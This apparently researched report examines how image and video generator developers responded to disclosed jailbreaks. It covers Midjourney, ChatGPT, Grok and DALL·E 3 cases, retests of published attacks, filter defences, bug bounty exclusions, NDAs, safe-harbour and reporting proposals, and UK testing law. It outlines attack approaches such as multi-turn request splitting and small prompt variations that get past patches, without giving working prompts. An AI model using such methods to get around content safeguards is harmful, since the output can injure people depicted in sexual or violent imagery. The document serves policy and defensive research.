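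A larger gap in the usual justification is that it compares publishing only with saying nothing, when authors can also tell the developer first and publish later. Even if all four steps are true, it could still be better to email the company 90 days before posting the paper. The weakness would exist either way, and researchers would still read about it three months later. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues explain in their ethics statements why publication could not wait until the developer had been warned.

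Researchers can have reasons not to wait before publishing. Two similar attacks appeared four months apart, so a group that holds its paper back for three months runs a real risk of coming second. Notifying the developer also achieves less for an open-weight model such as CogVideoX, because people keep using old copies. And if nobody at the company reads the email, waiting gives anyone who already knew the attack 90 more days to use it.

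## What happened after developers were told

Companies seldom announce that they have fixed a reported weakness, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who reported one and later described the company's response. Nearly all of these cases involve still images. They are somewhat informative about video, since OpenAI and Google have offered both image and video generators with similar filters, but a fix that works on a single image may fail on video.

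A developer may block the exact request in a report, block all requests that exploit the same weakness, or change nothing. Testers can distinguish a narrow block from a broad one only by retesting with variations of the reported request.

In October 2025, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, announced that it had got past Sora 2's identity checks within 24 hours. The test shows how fast an outsider could find a weakness in a new video product, but little about whether OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI has closed Sora, so nobody can check whether the same approach later stopped working.

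### Reports that brought a response

*SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the image generator Midjourney. The researchers told Midjourney about it on 31 August 2023. On 25 March 2024 they told Stability AI, whose DreamStudio product had a similar weakness. Both companies agreed to publication in letters that the paper prints. Midjourney wrote that it had taken the results "under advisement". Stability AI wrote that the examples had let its staff reproduce the problem quickly, and that it would deploy a fix "in the near future".

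The researchers later reported that the risk from the specific requests in their paper had fallen significantly in Midjourney's version 6 and in the latest version of DreamStudio. Midjourney released version 6 in December 2023, nearly four months after the report. This looks like a success for private reporting, though perhaps a narrow one, because the researchers gave no success rates for the newer versions and covered only requests that the companies had already seen.

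Reporting the attacks to developers may not have caused all of the improvement. Midjourney released version 5.2 in June 2023, before it heard from the researchers, and their requests for nudity already worked less often on that version than on version 5.0. A small change to the wording brought the explicit images back. An update can therefore weaken an attack by accident, which would look like a deliberate fix to anyone who retested only the old wording.

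OpenAI has responded to two reports about ChatGPT's image generator from Mindgard, a British company that sells AI red teaming. The first concerned sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that the company discovered the weakness on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that a changed version of the request still worked.

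The second report concerned an innocent-looking request that led ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual images. According to a June 2026 BBC article, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, the researchers alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI tried to block the request, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers then made further small changes to the request, and ChatGPT still produced concerning images.

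OpenAI's phrase suggests that it meant to block a class of requests, but if the researchers are right, it blocked only part of one. Mindgard wrote in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, and guessed that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's underlying behaviour. Mindgard can't see OpenAI's filters, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they fail. It also gave no success rates from before and after the change. Even if the new safeguards had cut the rate from one try in two to one in fifty, a patient tester could still have found an image to show a journalist.

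OpenAI heard about the same weakness twice, first privately and then from the BBC, and it responded publicly within weeks of the BBC's enquiry. The timing suggests that publicity makes companies act, but does not prove it, because OpenAI may already have been working on the problem when the BBC called. The BBC did not disclose what the researchers had typed, so if its enquiry did prompt the new safeguards, public pressure worked without publication of the method.

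Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had a longer dispute over OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the model behind Microsoft's image generator. In December 2023 Jones told Microsoft about a way round the model's safeguards, and Microsoft referred the matter to OpenAI. Jones then posted an open letter, but took it down when Microsoft demanded it. After Jones wrote to US senators in January 2024, OpenAI said the technique did not get past its safety systems. In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and CNBC published examples of images the generator had produced. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the terms in CNBC's article. CNBC still obtained violent images with other terms, so this is a fairly clear case of a company blocking individual inputs.

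### Reports with no visible result

Other researchers report telling a company about an attack but don't say whether it was fixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who wrote *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, notified the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through feedback channels and email. They sent steps for reproducing their attack, along with suggested defences. They made their code public but put their unsafe examples behind a password. Their ethics statement doesn't give the dates of the reports or mention any reply.

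Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that they reported an attack on image generators to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026, and that neither company had sent a substantive response by 15 September. Twenty-two days is a short time in which to judge whether a company will fix a flaw. The researchers used OpenAI's public form for reporting content and the feedback function in Google's AI Studio, which may partly explain the lack of response. Staff who sort complaints about individual images may not recognise a report about a general weakness, or know which engineer to send it to.

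Mindgard fared no better with xAI, which has a dedicated safety address. It wrote there on 12 June 2026, after finding that the request it had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. It received an automated reply the same day and lists no further contact before it published on 14 July.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) adds some conflicting evidence about whether anything had changed by then. The researchers sent Axios a video of the attack working the weekend before publication, but Grok refused every time Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. That is plausible, since a request that works one time in ten would fail five independent tries in a row 59% of the time. A few refusals therefore can't show that a developer has fixed anything.

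Reporters had already tested Grok in two rounds. According to Malwarebytes, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one, but with so few requests the drop could be chance. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a different problem, the failure to remove existing images. Even if a company stops its generator from making new images, that doesn't help the women in those still online.

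The next table gives the timing of the reports for which researchers published dates.

| Report | Developer told | Findings public | Time between | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, on Midjourney | 31 August 2023 | September 2023 | At most 30 days | Written acknowledgement; reported requests later posed less risk |
| Mindgard, first ChatGPT report | 28 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 22 days | OpenAI said it had fixed the problem; a variation worked |
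| Mindgard, second ChatGPT report | May 2026 | June 2026 | Under two months | Automated reply, then new safeguards after the BBC's enquiry; variations worked |
| Mindgard, on Grok | 12 June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 32 days | Automated reply |
| Li and colleagues, on OpenAI and Google | 24 August 2026 | By October 2026 | At most 68 days | Nothing substantive by 15 September |

None of these developers had the 90 days that software companies commonly get, so the cases are a poor test of coordinated disclosure with a full deadline. A company could fairly complain that researchers published while it was still working on a fix. But a researcher who receives only an automated reply has no reason to think anyone is working on one.

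These are also the cases somebody chose to describe. When a company quietly fixes a weakness after a private email, there is no public record unless the researcher writes about it, and a security company gets more attention for reporting a failed repair than a successful one. The share of successful repairs could therefore be higher than these cases suggest.

### Why an old attack may fail on a retest

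Another way to look for repairs is to rerun published attacks on current products. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company White Circle did this with image generators. They tried three older attacks on DALL·E 3, and human reviewers confirmed no successes. They also tried 2,048 requests that another research group had released. An AI judge accepted 0.8% of the results as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's newer model.

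The researchers say that developers have often patched handwritten requests that used to work. But their experiments suggest that much of the fall in the published attacks' success rates comes from stricter judging, not from patches by OpenAI. One attack, with a reported success rate of about 31% on DALL·E 3, may never have worked as well as its inventors believed. When the researchers reran it, the type of automatic nudity detector used in earlier work counted 17 of 33 requests as successes. A stricter judge, checked against human labels, counted only 3 images from 990 attempts in the same run. The first figure counts requests and the second counts images, so they are not directly comparable, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

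The 2,048 released requests are also weak evidence of repair. They were developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open-weight model, so many may never have worked on DALL·E 3.

The new attack in *RISE* allows a rough comparison between an older OpenAI product and a newer one. With three tries per request, human reviewers confirmed forbidden nudity for 13.3% of requests on DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023, and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. The lower rate is consistent with OpenAI having learned from several years of attacks. For graphic violence, however, the rate was higher on the newer product, at 19.1% compared with 5.4% on DALL·E 3, after a correction for the judge's false alarms. The researchers used a different AI model to write the violent requests for DALL·E 3, so the gap may be partly artificial. Still, a product can become much harder to misuse in one way while staying weak, or getting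 weaker, in another.

Kharlapenko and colleagues state that they "coordinate with affected vendors before publication". Their ethics statement includes no dates or vendor replies, so readers can't tell how much warning the companies had. The researchers withhold the successful requests and the strategies behind them, but they plan to release the software that searches for such strategies. That would let a capable reader produce new ones.

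### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed

Developers and researchers disagree about how much repair to expect. Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty, regards them as problems that need long-term work. There is a technical case for this view. Ba and colleagues argue that a filter learns from examples people have labelled as safe or unsafe, while a generator learns associations from an enormous collection of images. The filter can therefore pass a request that the generator associates with something harmful. Blocking a single request leaves that mismatch in place, and a great many other requests may exploit it.

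The record of the best-defended systems also partly supports Google's position. The BBC reported that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found jailbreaks in every system it examined. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that the contest was "a game of cat and mouse".

A developer may be able to make a particular attack useless without removing every weakness. *Rapid Response* (2024), by Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues (a different group from the Peng and colleagues who attacked video generators), tested this on language models. The researchers took one example of each kind of jailbreak, had an AI model write many variations on it, and trained an input filter on the variations. The filter cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, which would reduce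 a 48% success rate to 0.2% or less. It cut the success rate of less similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 15, which would reduce the same 48% to 3.2% or less.

By this standard, OpenAI's trouble with small changes to a single request looks more like a result of how much effort the company chose to make than a limit of the technology. However, the experiment involved text jailbreaks, which often contain odd wording that a filter can learn to recognise. A request for a harmful picture or video may consist entirely of ordinary description, so a filter trained on such requests may start to refuse innocent users who want something similar.

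*RISE* includes a more relevant test, on still images. The researchers set up an open-weight image model behind OpenAI's moderation filter and trained two older kinds of attacker against it. With a permissive filter, the attackers succeeded in 8.3% and 13.0% of images. The researchers then tightened only the threshold at which the filter blocks a finished image, and both rates fell to zero without anyone identifying the requests involved. Their own new attack, with three tries per request, still got through the strict filter for roughly 3% of requests. A threshold that strict would presumably also block many harmless pictures.

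Defences aimed at one particular attack have done less well. Zhao and colleagues designed several against their own attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. The best defence, a check on the conversation as a whole, lowered the attack's success rate from 28.7% to 21.3%. Replacing the usual output filter with one that checked a written description of each picture raised the rate to 36.0%. Flagging conversations whose combined text was incoherent caught too many ordinary users, because people who refine a picture step by step also write in fragments.

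Li and colleagues had more success with a defence that works inside the model. It reduced their attack's success rate from 97.5% to 65.0% on one open-weight generator. It also made the model somewhat worse at harmless requests. When a user asked for a picture with several pieces of writing in it, the share of words the model drew correctly fell from about 94% to 87%.

None of these academic defences comes close to the 240-fold reduction in *Rapid Response*. One reason may be that the researchers built them as small additions to a paper about an attack, whereas a developer could train a filter on thousands of variations and on logs of real use. A more serious possibility is that harmful pictures and videos lack the textual signs that made the language-model filter so effective. Telling which explanation is right would require a rapid-response experiment on a video generator, in which attackers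 can change their approach after each new block.

The experiment is weaker evidence for publishing attacks than it seems, though supporters of publication sometimes cite the speed of such repairs. If one example of an attack is enough to train a filter, a researcher can email that example to the developer. Stability AI's letter also suggests that private reports can work, since its staff could reproduce the problem from examples the researchers had sent privately. The case for publishing is stronger when an attack affects many products. Mindgard's request worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, and the company says it worked on a variety of other models as well.

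### Defences for video

Published attacks on video generators have at least led to published defences. T2VShield, by Liang and colleagues, is meant to work with any text-to-video model, including commercial ones with secret inner workings. Before generation, a language model analyses the user's request, consults related examples and rewrites the request to remove harmful meaning. After generation, a detector examines both short stretches of the video and the whole, looking for inconsistencies over time and between the video and the text. This addresses the weakness of filters that check frames separately.

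In tests on five video platforms, T2VShield reduced jailbreak success rates by up to 35% compared with other defences. That is the best case, and even with a reduction of about a third, most of the previously successful attacks would still succeed. A developer would also want to know how many harmless requests the defence spoils. Rewriting a prompt can spoil a request without refusing it. For example, a film-maker who asks for a tense scene may get a bland one without being told why.

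Later work on images gives a reason to doubt that rewriting will keep working against new attacks. Li and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite 120 requests made with their attack and 600 ordinary harmful requests from existing collections. When four open-weight models generated images from the rewritten versions, the ordinary requests led to unsafe images 34.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for the attack. Telling another rewriting model to ignore the part of the request that the attack exploits lowered the attack's rate only from 80.4% to 72.5%. T2VShield rewrites requests more elaborately, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they do show that an attacker who knows a product rewrites requests can design around that step.

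T2VShield shares authors with T2V-OptJail, the attack on Pika, Luma and Kling. This supports attack research, since people who have broken a filter know what a better one needs to catch. But it is also the strongest link between attack and defence, and it involves only a few researchers, who didn't need a published paper to learn how their own attack works. A better test of publication would be whether outsiders build a defence after reading about an attack, and whether that attack then succeeds less often on a commercial product.

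Evidence is scarcest for the last step. OpenAI, Google and Runway do not mention T2VShield when they describe how they guard their video generators, but companies seldom identify the parts of a filter, so this is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Speed may be an obstacle, because a defence that analyses each request and then the whole clip would be too slow for a live stream like Runway's. It could still check an ordinary video before the user sees it, but that would mean a longer wait and higher computing costs for every customer.

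## Where testers can report and what contracts and law allow

Several researchers who reported attacks on image generators received only an automated reply, or none at all. One reason is that AI companies' main reporting channels are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually ones that let an attacker steal data or take over an account. Most bounties exclude ways of getting a video generator to make a forbidden video, and someone who has done this has probably broken the product's terms of use.

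### What the companies offer

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including two run by OpenAI. OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty platform, accepts security vulnerabilities, has a route to publication and coordinates with other organisations. A tester who finds a harmful video would instead use OpenAI's public form for reporting content, which accepts safety incidents but has no route to publication and no coordination with other organisations.

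Many of the AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more hadn't heard of the public bodies that coordinate reports of software flaws. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to testers who fear losing their accounts.

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR.AI, were more critical in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks, and that both limited it to certain dangers. The table combines their account with the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

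| Company | Does a bounty or disclosure programme cover jailbreaks? | Other routes for harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and only for accepted applicants | Public form for reporting content |
| Google | No | Feedback buttons in the product, and a form for unlawful content |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | A safety email address |
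| Meta | No | Neither source describes one |

Neither source covers Runway, ByteDance, Kuaishou, MiniMax or Luma, whose products appear repeatedly in the attack papers. A researcher who breaks five video generators at once, as Lee and colleagues did, would have to work out each company's rules separately.

The routes in the last column have practical problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, which lets a user label a response as offensive or unsafe. Google doesn't acknowledge the report, and the user can't follow what happens to it. Google warns on its form for unlawful content that it may take no action. Both routes are for reporting a particular response, with no place to describe the method that produced it, so a reviewer could delete one video without learning that the same method can produce many others.

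Terms of use are a separate obstacle. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, trying to get harmful output violates the developers' usage policies, and promises of protection for security researchers may not apply because the same companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI does make allowances for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and Google has said that this lets journalists, academics and security researchers report problems through the feedback buttons. But the tester has to judge in advance whether Google will accept the purpose as scientific, and an automated system may suspend the account without checking the purpose.

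### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox (2024), both Google employees, explained the exclusion in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. They argued that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. This is fair when a user gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but it fits a sexual video of a real woman badly, because the video harms her, and she may never have used the product.

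Google also pays only the first person to report a given bug, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. This applies to video models too, since differently worded requests can exploit a single weakness. But the problem concerns only who gets the reward, so Google could accept unpaid reports without deciding who came first.

Their remaining objection was that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible. But a company can still gain a lot by blocking one class at a time, as *Rapid Response* showed for language models.

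Brown and Jaycox raised a further problem that seems more serious for video than any of these. Generative models give different answers to the same request, so Google's staff may be unable to reproduce what a tester saw. They then can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the behaviour is just rare. If it happens once in a hundred tries, fifty independent tries would miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and the staff would need roughly 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. At about a dollar per ten-second clip, confirming one report would cost an outsider about $300. A useful report on a video generator should therefore say how many tries the tester made and how many succeeded, because a single clip is poor evidence of how serious the weakness is.

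Google's experience with other AI bugs suggests that outside reports are worth reading. Its AI bounty received more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to change something. That rate is similar to the rate for Google's bounties in general. Brown and Jaycox said that Google would reconsider the exclusion and planned to offer some researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

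The AI bounty Google launched in October 2025 offers up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google encouraged people to report these issues through the feedback functions in its products.

An older set of rules, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, also excludes the use of an AI product to do harm that other tools already make possible. For video, this uplift test would exclude any forbidden clip that a free open-weight model could produce equally well. The test makes sense for setting rewards, but it can leave a company unaware of weaknesses in its own filters, and many of the company's users may not be able to operate the other tool.

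Google's bounty has one advantage over the weapons programmes discussed next, in that it doesn't try to control what a finder eventually publishes. It asks for reasonable notice before publication and pays only if the finder allows time for a repair. As Brown and Jaycox put it, "we buy bugs, not silence". But a person who finds a video jailbreak gets neither payment nor attention from the bounty's staff.

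### Secrecy without an end date

OpenAI's weapons bounty and Anthropic's equivalent require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's covers all requests, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that neither agreement has an end date, and that it is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

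A permanent NDA gives the company the report without the pressure of a publication deadline. It also keeps the method from people who would misuse it, which may matter a great deal for instructions on building a chemical weapon. But an NDA that covered only the details would do the same, and researchers could still say that a weakness existed and that the company took six months to remove it.

The companies also decide how serious a report is, often by criteria they keep private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a motive to understate how serious reports are, because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Even Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several developers before release, found that companies disputed severity, set their own timetables and did not guarantee that they would act.

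Some companies may have a motive not to answer reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company then called xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with screenshots, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain such silence, because a record that the company knew of a danger might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They infer this from companies' incentives, and staff with too many reports to answer would leave some unanswered anyway. A plaintiff could also use evidence that a company had ignored a warning.

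Their examples come from language models and concern weapons or hacking, so not everything carries over to video. The secrecy agreements apply least, because they bind people who enter particular bounties, and a tester who finds a way to make sexual or violent videos isn't eligible for those. That tester can publish the method but has nowhere to report it. A tester invited to work on a video model may have a secrecy clause in their contract.

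The complaint that companies grade reports by private criteria applies at least as strongly to video. Experts can often agree on whether instructions would help someone build a weapon, but the harm in a video depends more on context. A tester who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether the company rejected a report because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

Publishing a weapons jailbreak might help very few people do enormous harm, which favours keeping the method secret for a long time. Publishing a video jailbreak could instead help many people do serious harm to individuals. Much of that harm needs no expertise, so the number of newcomers who learn the method matters more than the ability of the most skilled among them.

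An AI company can accept jailbreak reports without requiring permanent secrecy. In 2026, Anthropic set up an unpaid scheme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government reportedly got access to the model suspended within days of its launch. The scheme's design isn't specific to hacking, so a developer of video generators could copy it.

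### A promise not to sue or ban

Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed two protections for outside testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Testers need both, because a company that doesn't sue them can still stop their research by closing their accounts.

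The technical promise is harder to keep because a tester's requests look like a misuser's. Under the proposal, an independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance and tell the company which accounts not to suspend. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a fair appeal. It matters that someone outside the company chooses the testers, because the company might choose people who would go easy on it.

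Misusers may pose as researchers, which is a reason to check testers in advance, but such checks favour people with university backing. Appeals are open to more people but may come too late for an experiment that requires sending all its requests in the same week. However it is worded, a company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or stop a person whose face appears in a test video from suing the tester.

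Copyright law adds to the legal risk in the United States. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions, and one already protects some security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI safety research asked for an exemption that would cover testing generative models for bias and other harmful output. The office declined to recommend it, concluding that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't remove.

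That reasoning supports the case for a safe harbour, because it attributes the problem to decisions that companies can change. But testers still lack certainty, since the refusal didn't settle whether every way of getting past an AI filter is lawful. A new round began in 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, listed 28 September as the deadline for comments on renewing existing exemptions. AI safety research has no exemption to renew, so its supporters would have to obtain a new one.

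The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give outside evaluators free access to the models it covers. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing or for publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

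The safety chapter may not cover video generators. The European Commission's guidelines count a text-to-video model as general-purpose AI if its training used more than about 10²³ computing operations. But the safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. A video model between the two thresholds would normally have to meet the EU's rules on documentation and copyright, but none on outside evaluation. The chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists sexual imagery made without consent only among further risks to consider. The promise also seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, which leaves out the uninvited testers who wrote most of the attack papers.

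### From one company's inbox to every affected developer

A safe harbour protects the tester but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the report. To address this, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, tried to adapt the procedures of software security. In the main catalogue of software vulnerabilities, a weakness counts only if it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A generator can produce a forbidden video on request even though its data remains secret, nobody has tampered with it, and it works for everyone else. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore prefer the broader term "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has set for the model.

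Their procedure starts with an extended model card, where the developer states what the model is for and what it should not do. A tester reports behaviour that falls outside this description. An automated process checks whether the behaviour can be reproduced, and an independent panel decides disputed cases. If many people use the model in a way the developer hadn't foreseen, the card's scope expands to cover that use. For a video generator, the card might state that the model should not turn a stranger's photograph into a sexual video, and a tester could then report how often it did so in tests.

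The automated check exists because users expect AI models to make some mistakes. An email filter will occasionally miss a spam message, but an easy method for getting any message past it is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues accept that some failures are so grave that a single instance counts as a flaw. Child abuse imagery surely belongs in that group, but for gore or trademarks, the developer would learn more from a failure rate than from one example.

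The procedure has some weak points. The developer writes the model card that others use to judge its model, and if the card is vague, few failures will count as violations. A developer can also dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check. Cattell and colleagues recognise this risk, and the independent panel is meant to address it, but the panel would need money and some power over companies that reject its decisions. Failures are also hard to reproduce on a hosted product, because users can't see which version they are using and a repair removes the evidence. Reproducing some failures also means making the harmful video again.

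In 2025, participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways of sharing what testers find, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Reporting an attack to one company isn't enough, because an attack that works on one generator often works on others, and companies have little reason to warn their competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other.

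Testers currently have to notify each organisation themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The forms also require different information, with 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on one run by MITRE, a US research organisation. Few include a question about whether the tester intends to publish soon, although the people who handle reports said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

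FLARE-AI, which the same group released in July 2026, is an attempt to replace these forms with one. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse material of children.
2. If it involves such material, the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities, and the system doesn't accept the report.
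3. Otherwise the reporter fills in six required fields and can add more, up to about 30.
4. The system produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. It keeps no central copy.
5. The reporter downloads the report and can choose developers, databases and public bodies to receive it.

Testers can report to CERT/CC, the American centre whose records of software flaws provided some of the evidence on patching. Its specialists review reports through the centre's existing system for coordinating repairs. If they think a report warrants action, they contact the affected companies and arrange disclosure with them. They can also issue a public identification number and a notice, as they would for a software flaw. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses the centre, presents this process as a way to check whether a flaw in one product exists in others built on the same technology.

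It is unclear how much of this would help with a video jailbreak. FLARE-AI accepts all kinds of flaw, but Longpre and colleagues list CERT/CC's scope as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's specialists might decide to coordinate on a leak of users' files but not on a violent clip. The consultation behind FLARE-AI involved 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. They included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from Runway, Luma or the Chinese companies that make many of the leading video generators.

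Its designers also acknowledge that a system for sharing unfixed flaws could attract attackers, or be abused if it lacks proper access controls. Not storing the reports makes the system less attractive to attackers, but each recipient still holds a copy, so a tester who sends an attack to ten companies has to trust the staff of all ten. Small developers may find it harder to connect their systems to the standard format, and they may also have the weakest filters.

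At its release, FLARE-AI was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws the researchers had already found, and they clarified confusing terms and added missing options. They haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Zhu and colleagues say the project took two years of work, during which they also tried out the earlier ideas on flaw disclosure with hundreds of testers at the DEF CON hacker convention.

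### An independent clearinghouse

A better form doesn't oblige anyone to grade a report fairly or repair the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes immediately. NDAs should keep harmful outputs and full attack requests confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Companies should publish their criteria for judging severity, and ideally allow an appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies should also regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other.

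In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A tester would register and submit a jailbreak, which staff would grade on a common scale with help from outside specialists. The clearinghouse would then tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time and start a limited period of secrecy. When that period ended, the tester could publish and would receive credit and a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

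Those statistics would be valuable even to people who oppose publishing attacks, because they would supply the missing repair times without revealing any method.

The clearinghouse plan has drawbacks. A store of working attacks on every major model would attract hackers. Funding from developers could make the staff reluctant to embarrass them, and identity checks would exclude testers who need anonymity. A common severity scale is also harder to write for video than for weapons. And a company that ignores reports sent to it directly could also ignore those from a clearinghouse, unless a law or the prospect of publication gave it a reason to respond.

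Parts of the plan already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about such weaknesses, though how often they do so isn't public. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Neither arrangement was designed for harmful video, and no independent body yet does everything Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

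### When the test itself is a crime

No contract with a company can protect a tester from laws against making sexual images of children. In the UK, making, possessing or distributing such an image is an offence even if AI produced it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) points out that a tester could accidentally commit this offence with videos as well as images.

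The law restricts companies as much as outsiders. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says developers are legally blocked from testing for abuse imagery, extreme pornography and sexual images made without consent, or face significant legal risk if they do. They therefore can't confirm that a safeguard works. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods. OpenAI's check of whether a classifier recognised children in ordinary pictures is probably an example. It measures one part of the defence but doesn't show whether a determined user could get past all of it.

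Reporting raises the same problem, because sending a company the forbidden video as proof may itself be an offence. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. Google's bounty program directs such reports to Google's form for unlawful content. Testers who accidentally find this material need to know whom to contact before they save or forward anything, which is why FLARE-AI includes a question about it at the start.

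Britain has begun to create a legal exception for testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and this power came into force on 29 June. An earlier version covered only investigating AI models built to produce abuse imagery. The final version also covers testing whether an ordinary model could produce it, and extends to extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

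The Act protects testers only after the minister has drafted regulations, got Parliament's approval for them, and authorised particular organisations. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, let the minister withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. As of early December 2026, ministers don't appear to have made any such regulations, so people who run these tests in the UK appear to have no more protection than before.

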